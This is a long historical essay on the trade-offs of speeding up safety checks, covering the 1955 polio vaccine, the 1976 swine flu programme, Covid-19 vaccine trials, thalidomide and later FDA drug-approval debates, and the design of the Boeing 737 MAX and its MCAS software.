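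The alternative to releasing the polio vaccine in April 1955 was releasing it slightly later, rather than having no vaccine at all. Stricter testing did slow supply. By 8 July the government had released only about 1.8 million cubic centimetres under the new rules, compared with 10.5 million before the suspension, and the worst of the polio season was still to come. But asking manufacturers for the records of failed batches would have caused much less delay, and officials rushed the release by skipping this check. When they finally asked, the manufacturers brought the records to a meeting on 5 and 6 May, little more than a week after the recall.

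### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that he and several others had a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. The new virus normally infected pigs, but at Fort Dix it had spread between people. Thirteen men had fallen ill, and blood tests suggested that several hundred had caught it. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it.

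The virus then disappeared. Searches in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no further spread between people. Officials had to judge whether it was about to return.

Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reconstructed the decision at the request of Joseph Califano, the new health secretary. When the CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but none gave a figure aloud. One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine and store it until there was more evidence. He thought doctors should be "conservative about putting foreign material into the human body". He also asked what evidence would make them change course, but nobody answered.

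David Sencer, the head of the CDC, then wrote a memo calling for vaccine for the whole population and an immediate campaign to use it. He described the choice as "go or no go". The warning became more severe as it moved up the government. Two days after Sencer finished the memo, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". On 24 March President Ford met a group of scientists, including Salk and his rival Albert Sabin, and asked whether anyone objected. Nobody spoke, though one of those present thought vaccination should wait for a real threat and later regretted keeping quiet. Ford announced the programme that afternoon.

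### Two decisions with one deadline

Officials had about two weeks to order the vaccine, but they could wait until the autumn to decide whether to use it. The order was urgent because manufacturers grew flu virus in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished making the next season's supply. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that the industry would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point and then needed months to restart.

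In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have separated the decision to order the vaccine from the decision to use it. It could have ordered the vaccine in March and announced that vaccination would begin only after a second outbreak of a stated size. This would have let the government wait to see whether vaccination was needed, with little loss of protection, provided that vaccination could keep up with the virus.

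Sencer's staff thought it could not. They expected a pandemic strain to spread across the country in less than two months, because air travellers would carry it. Vaccinating everyone would take two or three months, and each person would need another two weeks to develop immunity. Kilbourne, a flu specialist, had predicted a pandemic in the New York Times just as the Fort Dix virus came to light. Decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he still defended immediate vaccination.

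Neustadt and Fineberg thought the staff had been too pessimistic. The CDC's calculation was based on clinics closing on Sundays, and it left out the option of training a reserve of vaccinators in advance. One sceptical state health commissioner told them that in a real emergency his state could have vaccinated everyone it could reach within six weeks. In its busiest week that autumn, the programme vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that pace 150 million would have taken about 23 weeks. This doesn't settle whether the staff were too pessimistic, because there was no epidemic to bring people in for vaccination or to bring volunteers to run the clinics.

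Britain and Canada chose intermediate plans. Britain planned to vaccinate people at high risk and keep a small stockpile, and Canada aimed to vaccinate about half its population.

The American swine flu programme was delayed because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who refused to bottle the vaccine until Congress had taken on most of the legal risk. Vaccination began on 1 October 1976, more than seven months after the CDC had identified the virus. By then the southern hemisphere had been through its winter without an outbreak. Sabin had changed his mind in June and called for the vaccine to be stored. But the government had never decided what evidence would justify holding back, so seven months without an outbreak did not lead it to reconsider.

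Haste had also spoiled the testing in children. Several scientists asked for the spring trials to test two doses in children. The planners tested only one, because a campaign that had to reach each child twice would be much harder to run. A single dose either protected children poorly or caused too many reactions. Researchers then had to run a second round of trials, which lasted until November. By then there was enough suitable vaccine for only about one child in twelve.

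### Guillain-Barré syndrome

In November a Minnesota doctor reported that Guillain-Barré syndrome had paralysed a patient after vaccination. He had just heard of the possible link on a training cassette. The state's vaccination officer, Denton Peterson, rang the CDC, which showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature, found earlier reports and rang again as more cases appeared. On 16 December, with no sign of a pandemic, the government suspended the programme. It had vaccinated more than 40 million people, or 45 million by Sencer and Millar's count.

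A national study, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, later identified 532 people who developed the syndrome soon after a swine flu vaccination. It estimated that the vaccine caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all. Early estimates put the risk of death at one in two million, or about 20 deaths.

No ordinary trial would have found this. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, researchers would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people. The 1976 trials had several thousand volunteers. Even if one of them had developed the syndrome, it could have been a coincidence, since unvaccinated people get it too.

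Sencer and Millar, who had led the programme, still believed that the government had been right to put protection first. They wrote that if the virus had spread, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed its risk. Their view has some support, because a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills 10,000 people means 200 deaths on average, ten times the number from Guillain-Barré syndrome. But this calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, and leaves out Alexander's proposal to keep the vaccine ready. His plan would have paralysed no one if the virus did not spread. It would also have saved most of the same lives in a pandemic, provided that vaccination could begin quickly enough after a second outbreak.

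### Covid-19, 2020

The Covid-19 programme faced a disease that was already spreading, so waiting had an obvious cost. Vaccines had traditionally taken more than ten years to develop. In May 2020 the US government set up Operation Warp Speed, a partnership with industry that aimed to have one ready within months. The main savings came from doing things at the same time that companies usually do one after another:

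1. Scientists designed the vaccine as soon as they had the virus's genetic sequence. Moderna's vaccine uses messenger RNA, a molecule that tells the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. The company and the National Institutes of Health settled its design two days after Chinese authorities published the sequence. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. This was before Warp Speed existed.
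2. Companies overlapped the phases of testing. They normally try a vaccine on dozens of people, then on hundreds and then on thousands, and study each set of results before paying for the next phase. Moderna began its largest trial in late July, while researchers were still following the first volunteers. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech put all three phases into one study.
3. The government organised trial sites in advance. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes a network of clinics and laboratories that ran several companies' trials to a similar design, which also made the vaccines easier to compare.
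4. Factories began large-scale production during the trials. *Maintaining Warp Speed* notes that some of this work overlapped even with laboratory and animal studies.
5. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, advised on the design of the trials and reviewed results as they came in.

Manufacturing before approval mainly risked money, because the buyer could throw away doses of a failed vaccine before anyone received them. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* puts government spending on development and advance purchases at more than $18 billion. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the purchase orders at $29.2 billion in total. Pfizer would receive its $2 billion for 100 million doses only if its vaccine worked, so the company would have borne much of the loss from a failure. In other cases the government paid for development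 directly.

### What the trials could and could not show

Warp Speed saved time without making the main trials small. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, and in each trial about half received a placebo. Vaccine trials of this kind run until enough participants have caught the disease. In Pfizer's main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group had developed Covid-19. Because the groups were about the same size, this meant the vaccine had prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162).

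The epidemic therefore helped to make the trials fast. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* reports an earlier worry that controlling the virus would leave too few infections to test the vaccines, but cases in the United States soared that autumn.

The FDA did accept a shorter period of observation. For emergency use, it wanted at least half of the participants to have been followed for two months after their last dose, whereas for an ordinary licence it expected about six months. The two-month rule had a medical basis, because most known side effects of vaccines appear within weeks. In 1976 the extra risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome was concentrated in the first five weeks after vaccination. But the shorter follow-up meant that nobody knew how long protection would last when the first vaccinations began in December 2020. The companies soon offered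 the vaccine to people in the placebo groups, which made this harder to find out.

Even these trials were too small to detect very rare harms. Pfizer's vaccinated about 22,000 people, which gave it only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 100,000. Regulators had to rely on monitoring after release to find such harms.

In April 2021 US agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual kind of blood clot among nearly seven million recipients. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. At about the same time, doctors in Israel and the United States noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after messenger RNA vaccination. It mostly affected young men and teenage boys after the second dose. Early US data showed about 40 cases per million second doses among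 males aged 12 to 29. The FDA added a warning about myocarditis in June 2021.

Myocarditis was therefore more common in that group than vaccine-related Guillain-Barré syndrome had been among adults in 1976. The Covid-19 programme continued anyway because Covid-19 was killing people, whereas swine flu had not been. This supports Sencer and Millar's view that an epidemic would have changed how people judged the 1976 vaccine. It also shows why Alexander wanted evidence of an epidemic first.

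### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Some scientists thought the trials could have been much faster. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus, rather than waiting for them to catch it by chance. In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* replacing the usual large final trial with challenge trials, which they expected to bring vaccines forward by many months. They argued that healthy young adults could reasonably accept the risk, which was low for their age group, especially if many of them were likely to catch the virus anyway.

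The main medical objection to Covid-19 challenge trials was that doctors had no reliable cure to offer volunteers. Researchers had run such trials for typhoid, but they had studied the disease for decades and could treat it with antibiotics. Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues (2020) warned in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* that any risk assessment would need updating as the epidemic rapidly changed.

Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, raised a different objection, that the danger to volunteers is certain while the public benefits only if faster results lead to earlier vaccination. Evans argued that researchers needed good reason to expect earlier vaccination, and that the mere possibility was not enough.

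Britain's experience gives Evans some support. In October 2020 more than 100 scientists and other professionals, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter calling for challenge trials. Britain's first challenge trial began in March 2021 with a handful of volunteers aged 18 to 30, according to *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*. The conventional trials had finished months earlier. Some of the preparation was ethical work. Chiu and Hampshire (2025) say in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’* that the researchers followed World Health Organization guidance and consulted the public extensively before they began.

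Supporters of challenge trials can reply that governments chose to start late. If governments had begun preparing the virus and the clinics in April 2020, a challenge trial might have shown by the end of the summer that a vaccine worked, perhaps two months before the conventional results arrived in November. But a challenge trial would have been too small to show that the vaccine was safe for millions of people, so regulators would still have wanted a large safety study. Manufacturers were also still building up production in December, so earlier approval would at first have brought only a limited number of doses.

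Even those doses could have saved many lives in nursing homes that winter. In March 2020, nobody knew how fast the conventional trials would be. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, a history of the proposals, reports that many experts doubted a vaccine could be ready even in 12 to 18 months. Given those doubts, preparing for a challenge trial was a sensible precaution, and governments could have cancelled the trial if it became unnecessary.

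### What each programme overlapped, shortened or omitted

| Programme | Overlapped | Shortened | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio, 1955 | Production and early checks of batches with analysis of the field trial | Official review of the trial results, to a few hours | Testing of every batch in three laboratories; records of failed batches |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Production with vaccine trials and state planning | Debate over mass vaccination, to about two weeks | A stated trigger for using the vaccine; a two-dose test for children in the first trials |
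| Covid-19, 2020 | Phases of testing with one another, and with production and official review | Follow-up before first use, to about two months | None of the usual phases of human trials |

All three programmes made vaccine before it was approved, which saved months, and the risk was mostly financial. But finished vaccine also creates pressure to use it. In 1955 the laboratory had batches waiting on the day of the announcement and released 13 of them by the next day. In June 1976 several state officials opposed stockpiling because their plans for mass vaccination were too far along to change. Warp Speed reduced the pressure by paying for several different vaccines, so it could abandon one if necessary. It also set strict criteria for the trials before they began, as *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* notes, so the companies knew what they had to show before anyone could use their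 doses.

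## Drug approval: thalidomide, the cost of delay and the effect of deadlines

Governments hurried the three vaccines because they feared an epidemic, but thalidomide was only a sedative, and doctors already had others to prescribe. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in 1957, and it eventually reached 46 countries. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, advertisements called it completely safe, and doctors gave free samples to women with morning sickness.

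These claims rested on thin evidence. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* notes that routine tests on rodents had found no sign of poisoning. But a drug that doesn't harm an adult rat may still injure a human embryo. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes an early sign of trouble. Before the drug went on sale, a Grünenthal employee took samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956.

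One such birth could have been chance, and almost five years passed before two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, publicly linked the drug to a wave of birth defects. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. By the time other countries had followed, some 10,000 affected children had been born, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Many had severely shortened arms or legs, and some had damaged ears, eyes or hearts. Nobody knows exactly how many children were affected, or how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

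### What Frances Kelsey asked for

In September 1960 Merrell, a company in Cincinnati, applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide as Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey recalled in a memoir that the FDA published that her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

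The law favoured the company, because a drug was approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Reviewers could prevent this by declaring an application incomplete and listing its faults, and Kelsey and her two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, did so. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist noticed that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might explain why large doses had not hurt them. Kelsey objected that most of the 30 or so doctors' reports on patients were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Merrell sent more studies, and she rejected those too, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts.

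Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage in their hands and feet after months on thalidomide. She asked Merrell for every such case among its own patients. Joseph Murray, the company's representative, went to Europe and reported that the problem was minor and perhaps due to poor diet. Kelsey asked for supporting documents. In May she wrote to him that the burden of proof lay with the applicant, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

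The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult, nine months of exposure might injure a foetus. Merrell had studied only women in late pregnancy, whereas thalidomide damages the foetus in the first three months. Kelsey asked for case histories of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy. Merrell would not run a study but offered to put a warning on the label. Murray argued that the drug was so widely used that any problem would already have appeared.

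His argument had some force, since millions of doses are a large test, but such a test works only if somebody connects the injuries with the drug. A German doctor named Weicker nearly did. He wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they too had seen more of these deformities, and only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he concluded that something else was to blame. In fact the drug had never gone on sale there, and the pattern he found was what thalidomide would have caused.

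By September 1961 Murray was pressing for a release date. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reproduces Kelsey's memo of his call, which records that he wanted the drug in shops by Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Two months later he rang to say the German company was withdrawing it. Kelsey admitted she was surprised. She had never predicted missing limbs and had objected largely because there was "no evidence that it was safe".

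Thalidomide was rushed in the countries where it was sold, because a feasible check could have changed the decision to sell it. Before advertising it to millions, companies could have followed a few hundred women who took it early in pregnancy. Waiting also had a drawback. Merrell pointed out that people used barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, to kill themselves, and that this was much harder to do with thalidomide. Kelsey saw some truth in this but did not think it outweighed the drug's unknown risks.

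### Thalidomide in America and the law of 1962

Thalidomide still reached patients in the United States. A company could give an unapproved drug to doctors for research with almost no supervision, and Merrell used this exemption to promote thalidomide. Its sales staff told doctors that approval was close and that careful records were unnecessary. David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that more than 2.5 million tablets went to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reported to be pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. According to the FDA memoir, at least seven more were born to women who had obtained the drug abroad.

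The recall was slow because the FDA did not know how many doctors had supplies of thalidomide. Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, went only to the 30 or 40 doctors named in its application. The FDA got the full list in April 1962, and Merrell reported in July that the recall was complete. The supposed research had involved many patients but produced almost no information, because nobody had organised it to collect any.

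The news broke a long deadlock in Congress. Since 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices, and his main complaint was that companies charged too much for new drugs that did little good. Thalidomide won votes for a bill he had designed around that problem. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, with the rules that followed in 1963, made several changes:

- A company had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. The proof had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.
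- The FDA's silence no longer counted as approval.
- Before testing a drug on people, a company had to give the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trials, which the agency could stop.
- Patients had to consent to taking an unapproved drug, and companies had to report alarming side effects at once.

Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. The rules on human trials addressed what had gone wrong in America much more directly, but the effectiveness requirement became the law's most expensive and most disputed part. Seidman cites a 430-page application that Parke-Davis made for a drug in 1958 and one of about 72,000 pages that it made for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

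### Peltzman's count of the missing drugs

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the law cost patients far more than it saved them. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose single active chemical had not been sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

A fall after a law isn't necessarily a fall because of it, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without it. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when people buy more medicine and see doctors more often, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number that exist. Using data for 1948 to 1962, he obtained

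n = −2990 + 471X + 45.6P − 0.672N

n is the number of new chemical entities in a year. X is the logarithm of prescriptions sold and P is the logarithm of spending on doctors, each averaged over three years centred two years earlier. N is the number of new chemical entities introduced from 1945 up to the previous year. The last coefficient means companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year.

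The equation accounts for 80 per cent of the variation before the law. When Peltzman applied it to the years afterwards, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than actually appeared. He attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 years of data, since anything else that changed around 1962 would be counted as an effect of the law. Thalidomide itself, for example, might have frightened companies away from risky research. But thalidomide had been sold in Britain, so British companies had at least as much reason to be afraid, and Peltzman could compare the two countries. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for each one introduced in Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 from 1966 to 1971. The law therefore probably had more than a small effect, even if it did not cause the entire fall.

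Peltzman then had to show that the missing drugs were worth having. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with useless products before 1962, doctors should have abandoned many of those products after trying them. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. He used prices and sales to estimate how much each year's new drugs were worth to patients, beyond what they paid. The figure was about $491 million before the law and about $82 million after it, when fewer drugs were introduced. The difference of about $400 million falls to $330 million if a drug's benefits last only 15 years. After allowing for other effects, he compared the law to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all prescriptions.

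This test of value relies on doctors' ability to learn from experience. A doctor whose patient recovers after taking a new pill rarely knows whether the pill was responsible, so steady sales could mean that the drugs worked or that doctors never found out they didn't. Peltzman also left safety out of the article.

### Were the missing drugs any good?

Defenders of the law replied that it had mostly removed drugs that did not work. Peltzman's own data can be used to check this, because he went through the American Medical Association's published evaluations and marked down any drug that the association doubted or that seemed no better than a cheaper one.

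| Introduced | Not shown to work | No better than a cheaper drug | Effective | Not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 31 |
| 1964–70 | 2 | 7 | 85 | 19 |

The share of evaluated drugs that looked poor fell from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent, so the law may have improved the average drug. But if those proportions hold for all the drugs in Peltzman's yearly totals, the number of poor drugs fell from about eight a year to fewer than two, while the number of effective ones fell from about 33 to 15. Even if every drug the association left out was worthless, the number of effective drugs fell from about 24 a year to 12. On these figures, some of the missing drugs were useless, as the defenders said, but most probably were not.

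This calculation has two weaknesses. An effective drug may add nothing to similar ones already on sale, so a count of effective drugs exaggerates the loss. The calculation also leaves out products that combined existing drugs or sold them under new names. The number of these products fell from about 298 a year to 94. Most were combinations, which the association was especially critical of. Much of the law's benefit may therefore have come from the decline in these products, whose value Peltzman could not measure well.

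A Senate subcommittee under Gaylord Nelson took up the dispute in 1973. The FDA told it that the number of truly important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years. Peltzman answered that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant fall. According to Seidman, the agency also testified that Americans lacked no valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". The FDA itself decided which drugs met that standard, so the claim was nearly circular. Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that the British had and Americans did not. Peltzman, an economist, had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but declined to argue about their medical merits.

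William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, was better placed to answer. He compared the drugs that reached the two countries between 1962 and 1971 and reviewed the medical evidence on most of those available only in Britain. He concluded that delay had done American patients more harm than good. For example, some patients with asthma or heart failure could take the two British heart drugs but could not safely take propranolol, the similar drug available in the United States. Wardell's comparison is better evidence of harm than Peltzman's totals because it identifies the patients who went without. But earlier access also carried risks. Seidman mentions in a note that further side effects of the two heart drugs came to light after they went on sale in Britain.

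In 1974 the head of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, Richard Crout, withdrew the agency's claim that Americans were missing nothing, saying that some foreign drugs offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience. He said any lag was the inevitable result of the standards in the law. But part of the lag came from how the FDA had applied the law. It had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Agency staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block them, and that he distrusted the industry and thought there were already enough drugs.

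The FDA reorganised its reviewers to speed up approvals, and critics called this a purge. The doctors it moved included John Nestor, who had gone with Kelsey in 1962 to hear the first detailed evidence from Germany about thalidomide. A government inquiry later found that managers had sidelined reviewers they considered too hostile to the industry. The managers had sometimes used unlawful means, but they had not acted at the industry's request. The inquiry did not say whether the faster approvals were good for patients.

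Wardell proposed releasing new drugs earlier without repealing the law. At first, only doctors and hospitals equipped to watch for harm would receive them. Unlike Merrell's distribution of thalidomide, this release would have been staged, with proper records.

### Approvals just before a deadline

For years, most political pressure on the FDA was to refuse drugs. Its commissioner said in 1974 that he could not find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. The pressure changed in 1992, when drug companies agreed to pay fees towards the cost of reviews and the agency accepted deadlines in return. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months. Unlike in 1960, a missed deadline did not put the drug on sale. But Congress considered how well the agency met its deadlines when it renewed the fees, which paid for about half the work of reviewing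 new drugs.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether these deadlines led to worse decisions by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others it approved between 1993 and 2004. KFF Health News reports in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* that 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved near a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box", the most serious warning on an American label. The figure for the other 216 drugs was 3 per cent. The near-deadline group included the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

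The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would leave few other drugs to compare them with. Carpenter and colleagues had put fewer than a third of approvals in that period, so the two sides were evidently counting differently.

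In July 2008 Carpenter published corrected figures and the raw data. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings and said that many were missing from the FDA's records too.

| Analysis | Approved near a deadline | Severe safety problem | Other drugs | Severe safety problem | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 97 | 14% | 216 | 3% | 5 |
| July 2008 | 88 | 15% | 226 | 5% | 3.4 |

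The first four columns of figures come from the KFF Health News report on the correction, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The last column, calculated from those figures, is the odds of a problem among near-deadline drugs divided by the odds among the others, without adjusting for differences between the drugs.

Counting a few overlooked warnings cut the ratio by about a third because so few drugs were involved. The revised percentages represent roughly 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others, so a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from about 1.5 to 8. The link is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain.

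It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the problems. Reviewers may approve an obviously good drug early and argue about a doubtful one until time runs out, so doubtful drugs would cluster at the deadline even if nobody hurried. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to compare drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved just after it, since both groups took a long time to review but only the first met the deadline. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drugs, insisted that the agency never approved a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one. Carpenter replied that the deadlines reflected a wider pressure to approve drugs.

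Neither of them identified a check that reviewers had skipped, so the study cannot show that these approvals were rushed. It does give the FDA a reason to re-examine its last-minute decisions. Delaying all of them would be a clumsy remedy, because patients would also have had to wait for the about 85 per cent of near-deadline drugs that had no severe problem.

### A different standard for each disease

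A risk that is unacceptable in a sleeping pill can be reasonable in a treatment for a terrible disease. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia, and a doctor did report in 1965 that it was effective against a painful complication of leprosy.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, turned this idea into a calculation. Even a useless drug sometimes does well in a trial by luck. Regulators usually set the standard of proof so that this happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time, whatever the disease. A stricter standard lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more good ones. Isakov and colleagues looked for the standard that minimises the total expected harm from both errors. In its simplest form, that total is

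qαA + (1 − q)βR

q is the chance that the drug is useless, and α is the chance that a useless drug passes. β is the chance that an effective drug fails. A is the harm from approving a useless drug, such as its side effects, and R is the harm from rejecting an effective one, which grows with the severity of the disease.

Suppose a drug has a 50 per cent chance of working, and its trial is large enough to give an effective drug an 80 per cent chance of passing at the usual standard. If the regulator raises α, the chance that a useless drug passes, from 2.5 to 25 per cent, the chance of rejecting an effective drug drops from 20 per cent to less than 2. In this example, a standard of 2.5 per cent is best only if approving a useless drug does almost five times as much harm as rejecting an effective one. A standard of 25 per cent is best only if rejecting an effective drug does nearly eight times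 as much harm as approving a useless one.

Isakov and colleagues used a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the two harms, and worked out standards for 25 of the most lethal diseases.

| Disease | Usual limit on passing a useless drug | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 23.9–27.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 1.2–1.5% |

By this measure, a single standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The FDA could therefore have been too cautious about one disease and not cautious enough about another, whereas Peltzman and his opponents argued about whether it was too cautious overall.

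The looser standard would let through more useless drugs, and how many depends heavily on q. In the example above, about one in five approved drugs would be useless at a limit of 25 per cent. If only one candidate in ten worked, the share would be about 70 per cent. An easier test would also encourage companies to submit weaker candidates, which would raise q and make the calculated limit too high. Dying patients with no alternative might still accept those odds. But once several such drugs were on sale, doctors would need further trials to find out which ones worked, and patients may be reluctant to join a trial that could give them a placebo when they can buy the drug.

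## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design shaped by a competitor's head start

Boeing came under time pressure in 2011 because its European competitor, Airbus, had launched the A320neo in December 2010. The A320neo was an existing short-haul jet with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft and have it ready towards the end of the decade. He said customers had trouble seeing the sense in putting new engines on an old aircraft.

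That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, called Boeing's chief executive to say that the airline was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how quickly Boeing changed its mind. In July American ordered 260 Airbus jets, half of them A320neos, but also agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing formally launched the re-engined plane as the 737 MAX in August. An industry analyst estimated that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

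Updating an old design was not reckless in itself, since new designs have risks too. Boeing designed the 787 Dreamliner from scratch, and regulators grounded it worldwide in January 2013 after two battery fires.

### From larger engines to MCAS

Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand, so the aircraft sits low. The engines on the previous version cleared the ground by only 17 inches. To fit larger engines on the MAX, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

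The engines' new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. At high angles the MAX tended to pitch up further, and in one test manoeuvre the pilot felt the control column slacken, although the rules required smooth resistance. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

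Boeing's engineers turned to software instead. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The first version activated only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

In March 2016, a year before the MAX was approved, test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing's managers agreed to let MCAS act at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. MCAS could also activate repeatedly.

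The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep climb, the software would push the nose down in level flight. Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and correct this, and observed a typical reaction time of about four seconds. But in a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the slow reaction in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no evidence that it told the regulator, the airlines or their pilots.

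Employees did ask about the weak points. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down at once. That month an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot who kept fighting the system could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

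### A promise about training

Airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new model without simulator training. In December 2011, a month before applying for approval of the MAX, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if US regulators required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

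Boeing therefore had a financial reason to avoid anything that might lead to more training, before its engineers knew what the new engines would require. In 2013 it rejected a backup system for estimating airspeed, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. That year, employees also discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser.

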